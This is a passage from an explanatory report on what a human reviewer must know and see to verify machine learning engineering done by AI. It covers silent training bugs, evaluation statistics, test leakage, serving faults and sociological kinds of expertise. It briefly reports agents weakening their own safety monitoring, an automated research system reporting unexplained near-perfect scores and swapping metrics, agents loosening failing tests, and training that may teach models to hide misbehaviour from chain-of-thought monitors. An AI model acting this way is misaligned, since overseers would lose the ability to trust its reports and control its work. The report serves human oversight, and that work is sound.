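# What qualifies a human to verify machine learning engineering done by AI

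## How AI came to do the engineering and what is left for people to check

Machine learning engineering is the work of writing, running and changing the code, data and settings used to train, deploy and evaluate machine learning models. Until about 2025, engineers did nearly all of this work themselves. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and engineers spend much of their day giving instructions and checking the results. The reviewer is the human who checks a change and can accept it, refuse it or ask for more work on it. Verifying a change is stricter than approving it, because the reviewer must establish, on grounds they can state, that the change does what its requester wanted and has no harmful side effects.

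### Training, evaluation and deployment code

A machine learning model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training code sets the parameters automatically. It feeds the model a batch of examples and computes a single number, the loss, that grows as the model's outputs get further from the desired ones. Then it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. For the largest models, this loop runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips, so much of the training code does supporting work. It filters data, divides the work among machines, saves copies of the model and restarts jobs after a crash. Some of the most important decisions are settings, such as how large each shift should be or how much of the data should be computer code.

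Training often has a later stage called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program grades the attempts. The training code then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a flaw in the scoring program ends up in the model.

Evaluation code gives a model questions or tasks, extracts the answers from its output, compares them with the correct ones and adds up a score. Laboratories use these scores to decide which training ideas worked and whether a model is safe to release. Deployment code makes the finished model available to users. It loads the parameters onto servers, distributes incoming requests among them and runs the filters and monitors around the model.

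A bug in a payment system usually causes a failure that somebody notices, but a machine learning training program that reads slightly wrong data will still run and produce a model, only a worse one. An error that lets a program run and produce plausible but wrong numbers is a silent fault. Silent faults are the main reason that checking machine learning code takes more than watching whether it seems to work.

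### Code review when people wrote the code

Engineers on a team share one body of code, the codebase. To change it, an engineer edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which submits the proposed changes for review. The pull request shows the old lines against the new ones, with a short description of the purpose. For a change to training code, the author often attaches the results of a small trial run. Automatic tests run on the new code. A colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions, and may ask for revisions. The changes merge into the codebase only after the colleague approves them.

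This worked for several reasons that no rulebook mentioned. The author had to think through the code to write it, so at least one person understood the change before anyone else saw it, and that person could answer questions. Code usually took longer to write and debug than to read, so a team could more or less keep up with reviewing its own output. Reviewers also wrote similar code themselves for most of the week, which kept their skills fresh without separate practice.

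Human review never caught every bug. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now has an AI reviewer read every proposed code change before it can be merged. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses Claude to develop further models, describes a retrospective test in which the reviewer, run on every change, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that got past capable engineers and caused incidents on the claude.ai website.

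When an AI writes the change, code review loses its informal supports. The person who opens the pull request may be reading the code for the first time, just like the colleague who has to approve it.

### How much of the work has passed to AI

AI took over the engineering in steps. From 2023, engineers asked chatbots for snippets of code and pasted them into their files. They then began using coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run programs and work through many steps on their own. Before Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. AI could also complete longer tasks. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6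 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

In one incident that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

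Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus the company filed in October for its stock-market listing. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the figure, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gives more detail from an amended version dated November 2. Anthropic's average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

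These percentages measure who wrote the lines, not who decided what to write, how hard it was or how much it mattered. A one-line change to a training setting can matter more than ten thousand lines of routine tests. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality. It had earlier put the growth in daily output at eightfold for the second quarter, and said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. The jump from eight to 45 in a single quarter is also somewhat suspect, because the earlier number describes the typical engineer and the later one is an average, which a few people running large fleets of agents could raise a lot.

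The volume of code is still the more informative statistic for a reviewer. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, and the amount to read grew in step with the amount contributed, reading with the same care would now take 45 hours a day. Even if nine-tenths of the new code needed no reading, the rest would take four and a half hours a day.

Writing the code is also different from running the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that "led" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. The paper points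 out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

OpenAI counts time instead. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, added up over many agents working at once, including agents that other agents had launched. The ratio measures activity, so an agent that spends an hour making no progress adds as much to it as one that spends the hour fixing a fault.

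OpenAI also reported that, over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues note that an intervention may come from someone who understood the code or from someone who merely saw that the output looked wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often people understood the code.

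Google's figures look more modest, partly because they measure something different. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results. That figure covers all of Google, most of which does not build models. For Google's AI laboratory, the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that some components had been automated with humans still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

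This does not conflict with the high shares of AI-written code elsewhere, since an AI can write every line of a change that a human steered. The 88% includes both slight and heavy involvement, since one corrective sentence and a rewrite of half the code can both count as steering or contributing. It also doesn't show whether anyone read the remaining 12% before it merged. The laboratory's account has since shifted. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29.

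People now work mostly at the start and end of the process. At OpenAI they set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system; high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents produce. Anthropic says its staff likewise choose which problems matter and which results to trust. People read less of the code produced in between. Bodkin and colleagues found that review comments per line of code were falling in leading open-source AI projects, and they quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic expects that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it, human review will become the bottleneck of AI development. A company racing its competitors is under constant pressure to relieve such a bottleneck, and the quickest way to do so is to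 check less.

### What there is to establish

Checking a change can mean confirming that the code does what was specified, that the specification was right, or that the AI did only what it was asked to do. A change can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, an agent asked to make an evaluation run faster without altering the scores could do that and also make changes nobody requested.

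The engineer can check whether the new code runs as specified by running the old and new versions on the same models and comparing times and scores. Machines do most of this checking well, and AI performs best on work that can be checked this way. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small model, and the program must still pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But passing the checks shows only that the code meets the requirements they cover. If the agent misread the request and wrote both the code and the checks, both can contain the same mistake, and the code will still pass.

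Checking whether the specification was right means asking what the engineer needed. The scores may match on short answers when the next model will give long ones, or the faster evaluation may measure the wrong ability, as the original did. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows the difficulty at a larger scale. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 in computing. This was nearly a complete success by the rubric that people had written, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. Checking the agents'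 code against the rubric would not have revealed this, so someone had to ask whether the rubric measured the right thing.

The hardest of the three to show is that the AI did nothing unrequested, because there is no limit to what it might have done. The agent that sped up the evaluation might also have deleted stored results, given itself wider access or switched off a safety check that was slowing it down. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. In July OpenAI had temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

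A pull request shows the lines that an agent proposes to change, but not the commands it ran, the files it opened, or the jobs it started or stopped along the way. A reviewer who understands every line of the change can still miss harm caused by those actions if they don't have the logs. Being qualified to verify the work therefore depends partly on having access to those logs, however much the reviewer knows.

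### The question and four answers to it

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, called for a rule that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues cite this statement and add that approval without comprehension is meaningless. If they are right, a laboratory could have a human sign off on every change and still defeat the rule's purpose. What must a person know, be able to do and have access to for that sign-off to count as verification?

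The most demanding view is that only someone who could have done the work can check it, because people learn to see the faults that matter by making them. A second view is that the reviewer only needs to understand the work well enough to question it and recognise a bad answer, which sociologists of science treat as a kind of expertise separate from the ability to do the work. Others expect tests, machine-checked proofs and AI reviewers to do so much of the checking that a person with fairly modest knowledge can supervise the rest. The last view is that no individual qualifies alone, and that the organisation has to prove its people understand what they approve. One proposed method is a comprehension audit, in which those responsible for a piece of AI development explain it to independent auditors.

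## What a reviewer has to notice in training, evaluation and deployment code

Reviewers can meet silent faults in a team's own code or in the libraries that engineers use to build neural networks. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that standard tools catch crashes, endless loops and memory errors in these libraries, but a wrong output or a wrong gradient gives no such signal. (The gradient determines how far and in which direction a training step shifts each parameter.) *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examined such faults in Keras and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, and surveyed 103 TensorFlow users, who generally agreed that the effects were significant. A reviewer can therefore approve a correct change and still get wrong numbers because of a fault in the library.

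The cost of training and the noise in its results make bugs harder to confirm. An engineer can rerun a change to a website in seconds, but a laboratory can seldom afford to repeat a large training run to check one line. Small trial runs are affordable, but two runs of identical code often end with slightly different scores because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. A bug that lowers the score by half a point is therefore hard to distinguish from random variation.

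### A wrong average in training code

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training code computes a loss for each token the model tries to predict. A batch of text is often too big for a chip's memory, so the code splits it into micro-batches, processes them one after another and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. Engineers call this gradient accumulation.

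Suppose an AI simplifies this code so that it averages the micro-batches' mean losses. One micro-batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and the other has 300 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The new code computes (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5, but the correct mean over all 400 tokens is (100 × 2.0 + 300 × 1.0) / 400 = 1.25.

The error also affects the gradient, which comes from the same average, and this matters more than the wrong number in the log. Each token should have a weight of 1/400, but the new code gives a weight of 1/200 to each token in the short micro-batch and 1/600 to each token in the long one. A token in the short micro-batch therefore influences the model three times as much as one in the long micro-batch, so the model learns more from short texts than its designers intended.

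Every test may pass, because programmers tend to test such a function on small made-up batches of equal length, where the two formulas agree exactly. The output also has the right format, the loss falls during training, the model improves, and a loss of 1.5 looks as plausible as one of 1.25.

Widely used training libraries had this fault until late 2024. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the developers of the model-training tool Unsloth, recounts that one researcher noticed the problem in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Sixteen examples should produce the same loss whether the code processes them together or in micro-batches, but the developers found that the loss rose when they used more micro-batches. When they removed the division from the loss calculation, the loss curves matched, which showed that the code was dividing by the wrong number. More precise arithmetic had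 made no difference, contrary to a popular theory that rounding errors were the cause. Within days, the developers had worked with Hugging Face on a correction to its library, one of the most popular.

The rounding theory may partly explain why the fault lasted so long, since rounding does cause small discrepancies. A reviewer also cannot rely on the reported loss being too high, as it was in Unsloth's runs, because the fault can also make it too low. If the 100 tokens had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 300 had 2.0, the faulty code would again report 1.5, but the correct value would be 1.75.

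The fault can still return. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains that the library now divides by the number of predicted tokens across all micro-batches. But if an engineer supplies a custom loss function that leaves out this count, the library divides by the number of micro-batches. An AI could write such a function with no line that looks wrong, because the mistake would be a missing argument, and a pull request highlights only added, changed or deleted lines.

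To catch this, a reviewer needs to know that a mean of means equals the overall mean only when the groups are the same size, and that real texts vary in length. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to think of while reading forty lines that seem fine. The reviewer must also know which average the team wanted, because Fireworks AI, which sells model training as a service, lets customers divide by tokens or by sequences, and either choice can be deliberate. They can then ask for a quick check that compares the results of processing the same texts as a single batch and as micro-batches of unequal length. In the forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a programmer traced a mismatch of this kind to the same cause.

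### A two-point gain in an evaluation

Suppose an AI reports that its new training method raised a model's score on 500 questions from 70% to 72%, or from 350 correct answers to 360. Before accepting this as progress, the reviewer needs to know how much the scores would vary by chance on a different 500 questions of the same kind.

The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share p of correct answers to n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points, for the old model and √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), or 2.01 points, for the new one. If the two runs are independent, the squares of their standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.01²), or about 2.9 points, which is larger than the two-point gain. Two equally good models would differ by at least two points, in either direction, about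 half the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take roughly 4,100 questions.

Usually, though, both models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at the questions on which the models disagree. If only the new model is right on b questions and only the old one is right on c, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The same ten-question gain can then be weak or fairly strong evidence:

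| Only the new model is right | Only the old model is right | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 98 | 2.9 points | 0.7 |
| 40 | 30 | 1.7 points | 1.2 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.9 points | 2.2 |

The top row has about as many disagreements as expected if the two models' results were unrelated. Only in the bottom row does the difference exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for taking it seriously. A reviewer who has only the two percentages cannot tell which row applies. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the differences between pairs of models, along with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

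Reviewers also need to check reported standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation programs are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and the 2.2 in the bottom row falls to between 0.9 and 1.3. Standard errors are also too small when the code treats grouped questions as independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a corrected formula for this case. In an extreme case, the 500 questions might cover 50 passages, with ten questions each, and a model that misread a passage would miss all ten. The evaluation would then have only 50 independent results, and the true standard error would be about three times the one calculated by treating all 500 questions as independent.

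None of these calculations accounts for randomness in training. If the AI trained each version only once, the gain might disappear with a different seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The reviewer has to know enough statistics to ask which sources of randomness an error bar includes, and enough about training to notice when one is missing.

### Leaked test data and changed parsers

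A gain in test score that is far too large to be chance can still be false because of leakage, which means that information from the test data got into the development of the model. The score then no longer measures how well the model handles new material. One line of code can cause leakage, for example by splitting a collection at random by paragraph instead of by document, so that paragraphs from the same document end up in both the training and test data. This raises the score without making the model any better on documents it has never seen.

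*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested for leakage in two "AI scientist" systems, which design experiments, write and run the code, and then write a paper. The researchers invented a task with sequences of coloured shapes and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. In 40 runs, neither system trained on the test data. But one of them, The AI Scientist v2, reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this.

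Anyone who knew how many labels were wrong would have rejected a score of 100% immediately. In real work nobody knows the highest achievable score that precisely, so the reviewer needs to know roughly what a good method scores on such a task and to trace where the test examples came from.

Test data can also leak through the choice of which result to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by their results on training data and on validation data, a separate set meant for choosing between methods. When the test results followed the same ranking, The AI Scientist v2 picked the best candidate 82% of the time and never the worst. When the researchers reversed the test results, so that the worst candidate had the best test score, it picked that candidate 49% of the time. A score selected this way is partly due to chance, even though no test question entered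 the training data. To catch this, the reviewer has to know that test data should play no part in choosing a method and find out what the selection program had access to.

A changed answer parser can produce a false gain without any leakage. The parser is the part of the evaluation code that finds the model's answer in its output. Suppose the old parser accepted only a bare letter, such as B, and an AI rewrites it to accept (B) as well. If the old model had put ten of its correct answers in brackets, the new parser alone would raise that model's score from 350 to 360, the entire two-point gain. The new parser may well be better, but the old score can no longer be used for comparison. A reviewer who understands that a score depends on the parser as well as the model can ask the engineer to run the new parser on the old model's saved outputs, which requires no new training or answers, and can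 read the cases where the parsers disagree.

Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with metrics, the formulas that turn answers into scores. They specified two metrics for a task, but in 16 of 40 runs The AI Scientist v2 reported neither and reported others instead, such as the training loss. They found no evidence that either system picked metrics to make its results look better, so a reviewer who looks only for cheating could easily miss the substitution.

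### Faults in serving a finished model

Deployment code can make a well-trained model's answers worse. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the decline to three separate bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the bugs, drawing on Anthropic's own account.

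One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, ones set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident page, dates the bug from August 5 to September 4. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, snowan's notes on the company's report, says it affected 0.8% of requests at first. A load-balancing change on August 29 then sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Users who got a wrong server tended to keep getting it.

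Another bug came from a bad configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The bug began on August 25 and lasted four to nine days, depending on the model.

In the remaining case, a code change triggered a bug already present in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPU. To choose each next token, the server first picked the most probable candidates using a fast approximate method. Different parts of the calculation stored numbers at different precision, and the method sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and Anthropic fixed it by switching to an exact method.

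According to the incident page, users' complaints led Anthropic to the bugs. The first bug had been active for about four weeks when the company opened an incident in early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. According to snowan, the company's evaluations did not detect the decline, privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, and the overlapping bugs produced contradictory complaints.

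The arithmetic that applied to the two-point gain also helps explain why the evaluations did not detect the misrouting. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, about four questions in a 500-question test would be misrouted. Even if all four answers were wrong, the score would fall by less than one point, well within its standard error.

A reviewer would have needed to know how requests reach servers, that Anthropic runs the same models on three kinds of chip, and that the same calculation can give slightly different results on each. They could then have asked for the next-token probabilities for identical inputs on every kind of server. Comparing these should reveal differences too small to change a test score. They would also have wanted separate results for each group of servers, because an average over all traffic dilutes the effect of a fault that ruins a small part of it.

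But a fault can also arise between components that each look fine. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change the company shipped on March 26, 2026. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Several human and automated reviews missed the bug, as did unit tests and tests of the whole product. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions that staff tested. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. In a later trial, one Claude model found the bug when it had the related code as context, while an older one did not.

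Detailed logs let an outsider document some of the damage. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms closely matched this bug and two other changes Anthropic had made around the same time.

### Reasoning that reached the scoring program

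Users notice when a model becomes forgetful, but they are unlikely to notice when a training fault makes it harder to monitor. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed an error that may have had this effect.

Models such as Claude write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and laboratories check it for signs of misbehaviour. If the scoring program in reinforcement learning receives this reasoning along with the answer, it can reward reasoning that looks good, and the model may learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning from the scoring program, but a technical error passed it on in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also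 affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time and that a separate error had already exposed reasoning in far fewer episodes during the training of Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the earlier error. This is hard to dispute, because a laboratory that knows about this kind of fault can write an automatic check for it.

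The scoring program would still have returned valid scores, so an ordinary test of its output would have passed. To find the fault, a reviewer had to know that the scoring program was not supposed to see the model's reasoning, a rule that might not appear anywhere in the code, and had to trace the text from the model to the scoring program. The reviewer could check this directly by reading exactly what the scoring program received. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 20 from the whole run will miss it about one time in five. Sampling a few episodes from each kind of task would work better, because the fault was concentrated in three areas.

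### The materials a reviewer needs

A pull request alone is not enough for most of these checks. The reviewer also needs records of how the AI arrived at the result:

| Material | What the reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Code changes, including settings and evaluation code | Whether an average, a data split or a parser has changed |
| Logs of commands, model outputs and scores | What the AI ran, how a paired comparison comes out, and how old outputs score under a new parser |
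| Samples of the data | Whether test material has leaked, and what the scoring program received |
| Random seeds | Whether a run can be repeated, and whether the gain survives a different seed |
| Discarded runs | How many attempts came before the reported one |

Discarded runs are easy to overlook because nobody plans to use them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that labels code "Non-Buggy" once it produces a results file, so code with a silent fault can pass. The system then gets up to 50 attempts to beat an existing method and stops when it succeeds. If the new method were exactly as good as the old one and the scores were noisy, each attempt would have roughly an even chance of scoring higher, and the system would probably report an improvement after a few tries. A reviewer who saw only the winning run couldn't distinguish that chance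 result from a real improvement.

The records also need dates. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, gives the example of an agent that changes the second step of an analysis without telling the researcher. The result of the eighth step, which depends on the second, is then out of date without anyone knowing. Barnes proposes a log of every change to a file, showing when it was made and whether a person or an AI made it. He also recommends breaking code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. In the training example, an engineer would deliberately put in the wrong average, and if every test still passed, the reviewer would know that the tests don't catch that error.

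Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. They had a language model look for four kinds of fault in AI-run research projects, using 200 cases for each kind, half of them faulty. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, and its accuracy on leakage rose from 45.5% to 80%. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, which may have made those faults easier to find than natural ones. The model also raised false alarms on 30% of the sound cases. If one project in ten were faulty, more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

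The experiment did not test human reviewers, who might do better or worse with the logs. With the paper alone, they would probably fail too, because a paper that never mentions a switch of test data gives a reader very little evidence of it. Outsiders often have little more than the paper and the code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that developers had released the code for 83% of 24 research systems, but had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

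## How sociologists distinguish kinds of expertise

Two reviewers with the same code, logs and data samples can differ greatly in how much they learn from them. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University have developed an influential way of classifying such differences. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they asked who should take part in technical decisions that affect the public. They wanted to include more people than certified scientists, but not everybody, so they proposed choosing participants by their expertise, which they treat as a real ability that comes from experience, with or without a certificate.

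Their main example was Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, in some respects better than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argued that the scientists needed only to learn to talk with the farmers well enough to absorb their knowledge, and that the farmers didn't need to learn radiation science.

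Sociologists distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field competently, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk expertly about work that one cannot do. The distinction grew out of Collins's decades of research among physicists searching for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. Crease (2007) recounts in *Experts* that Collins noticed over lunch one day that he was conversing seamlessly with the physicists, although he had not studied physics since school.

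### From beer mats to doing the work

Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) adds three lower levels. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the book, lists them all, and Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review, describes how people reach them. The example of gradient accumulation can illustrate each level:

| Level | Where it comes from | What a person at this level can do |
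|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | A fact short enough to print on a beer mat | Say that gradient accumulation saves memory |
| Popular understanding | Journalism and popular books | Explain roughly why the code adds up gradients |
| Primary-source knowledge | Research papers and technical documents | Write down the correct average over all tokens |
| Interactional expertise | Long conversation with practitioners | Ask how the code treats texts of unequal length, and recognise a bad answer |
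| Contributory expertise | Doing the work among practitioners | Write the code, find the wrong divisor and correct it |

Popular understanding is adequate only for settled science. While a question is still open, people slightly removed from the research tend to be more certain of the answer than the researchers are, because they hear a condensed version that leaves out the doubts. A manager who reads an agent's one-page summary of a training experiment is in much the same position.

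Primary-source knowledge comes from reading the real scientific papers, which makes its limits harder to see. Cardiff University's *Publications*, an annotated list of the group's work, summarises Martin Weinel's study of Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa. Mbeki read scientific papers on the toxicity of AZT, a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies, and barred its use for this purpose in public hospitals and clinics. He had mistaken the claims of a few mavericks for a serious scientific dispute. Weinel concluded that tens of thousands of babies suffered the consequences.

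People in a field know which publications their colleagues ignore. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Collins and Evans (2015) recall in *Expertise Revisited I* that gravitational-wave physicists paid it almost no attention. An outsider who found the paper in a library could not have known that. Similarly, a reviewer who knows a training method only from its paper may not know that engineers tried it and abandoned it.

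### Tacit knowledge

The top two levels require time among practitioners because much of what practitioners know is tacit, meaning they show it in practice but cannot fully put it into words. In the early 1970s Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser, and found that only those who had significant social contact with successful builders managed it. Such contact did not guarantee success. Bob Harrison had enormous difficulty building a second laser, even though the first, which he had built himself, was working on the other side of the laboratory.

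Collins later studied Russian measurements of sapphire quality, which Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat. He identified several reasons why visiting a laboratory teaches more than reading a paper, and some apply easily to code. An author and a reader may focus on different variables, so the author doesn't realise what needs explaining and the reader doesn't know what to ask. Experimenters also have habits whose importance they don't recognise. For instance, an engineer might always look at a few raw training examples before starting a run but never think to mention it in the instructions. A colleague sitting nearby would still pick up the habit.

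Some tacit knowledge can become explicit. Collins and two colleagues watched a veterinary surgeon search a ferret for its uterus six times, fail to find it and close the wound. The surgeon could not have written down how to search, but could tell a novice to stop after about six attempts. A similar rule of thumb in machine learning might be how many random seeds to try before giving up on a method.

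Collins and Evans think that a field's spoken language carries tacit knowledge too. To use it, people have to know which differences matter and what normally goes wrong, and they learn this by talking with those who do the work. This is why the classification ranks interactional expertise above anything reading can provide, and why such expertise takes so long to acquire. Collins needed nearly a decade of deep immersion.

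### Judging experts and their products

A reviewer also relies on meta-expertise, the ability to judge other people's expertise or its products. At its simplest, this means judging by outward signs. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* lists credentials, track record and experience, and rates experience as the best of the three, though it doesn't guarantee competence. Anyone can also judge whether a speaker seems honest and sure of the facts. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) consider such everyday judgements too unreliable to count in a technical decision.

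Outward signs are even weaker evidence of expertise when the worker is a language model. A person who talks fluently about training runs has probably spent years around them, so fluency is some evidence of experience, but a model can explain a faulty change as fluently as a correct one. Its benchmark scores are a kind of credential, but they come from other tasks. A track record is more useful, provided that somebody found the failures. An agent would have a perfect record if nobody noticed the three faults in its last hundred changes. The record can also go out of date without warning, as it did when bugs in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

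Knowing the particular worker helps more. People who lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria distrusted official reassurances because they remembered that its operators had not been fully open in the past. They didn't need to know physics to make this kind of judgment, which Collins and colleagues call local discrimination. A reviewer who has worked with one coding agent for months may know that it tends to loosen a failing test when it should fix the code, and so will look at the tests first.

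Other kinds of meta-expertise need some understanding of the subject. Technical connoisseurship is the ability to judge a product without being able to make it, as an architect can judge tiling without having laid a tile. Collins and colleagues extend the term to people who use a technology, which would include the users whose complaints led Anthropic to its server bugs. But connoisseurs can judge only what they experience, so nobody using Claude could have noticed from its answers that a scoring program had received the model's private reasoning during training.

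Downward discrimination is the ability to recognise that somebody knows less than oneself. Collins and colleagues give the example of a protester who thought that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because their developers had used radioactive markers, a mistake that takes very little science to see. A reviewer uses this ability to reject an evaluation of a model that was trained on the test questions. People cannot use it to judge those who know more than they do, so it becomes less useful to a reviewer as the AI's engineering improves. It remains useful where the AI's abilities are uneven, since an agent can write excellent code that calculates the wrong average.

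Referred expertise comes from another field. Directors of large physics projects have often never done research in the science they manage, but they know from their own field what such research involves. One of the two abilities that Collins and colleagues distinguished within referred expertise in 2016 is applying technical knowledge from the old field, which requires interactional expertise in the new one. A statistician who has learned how a team evaluates models could use statistics to reject a two-point gain reported without an error bar.

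The other is a feel for how scientists behave, such as knowing that champions of a method tend to insist that it is simple and that every rival will fail. A manager learns to discount such claims by working with people, but an AI agent may oversell its results in different ways or under different conditions. A reviewer of AI work is therefore safer relying on referred technical knowledge, local knowledge of the agent and downward discrimination than on a general sense of who sounds trustworthy.

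### The imitation game

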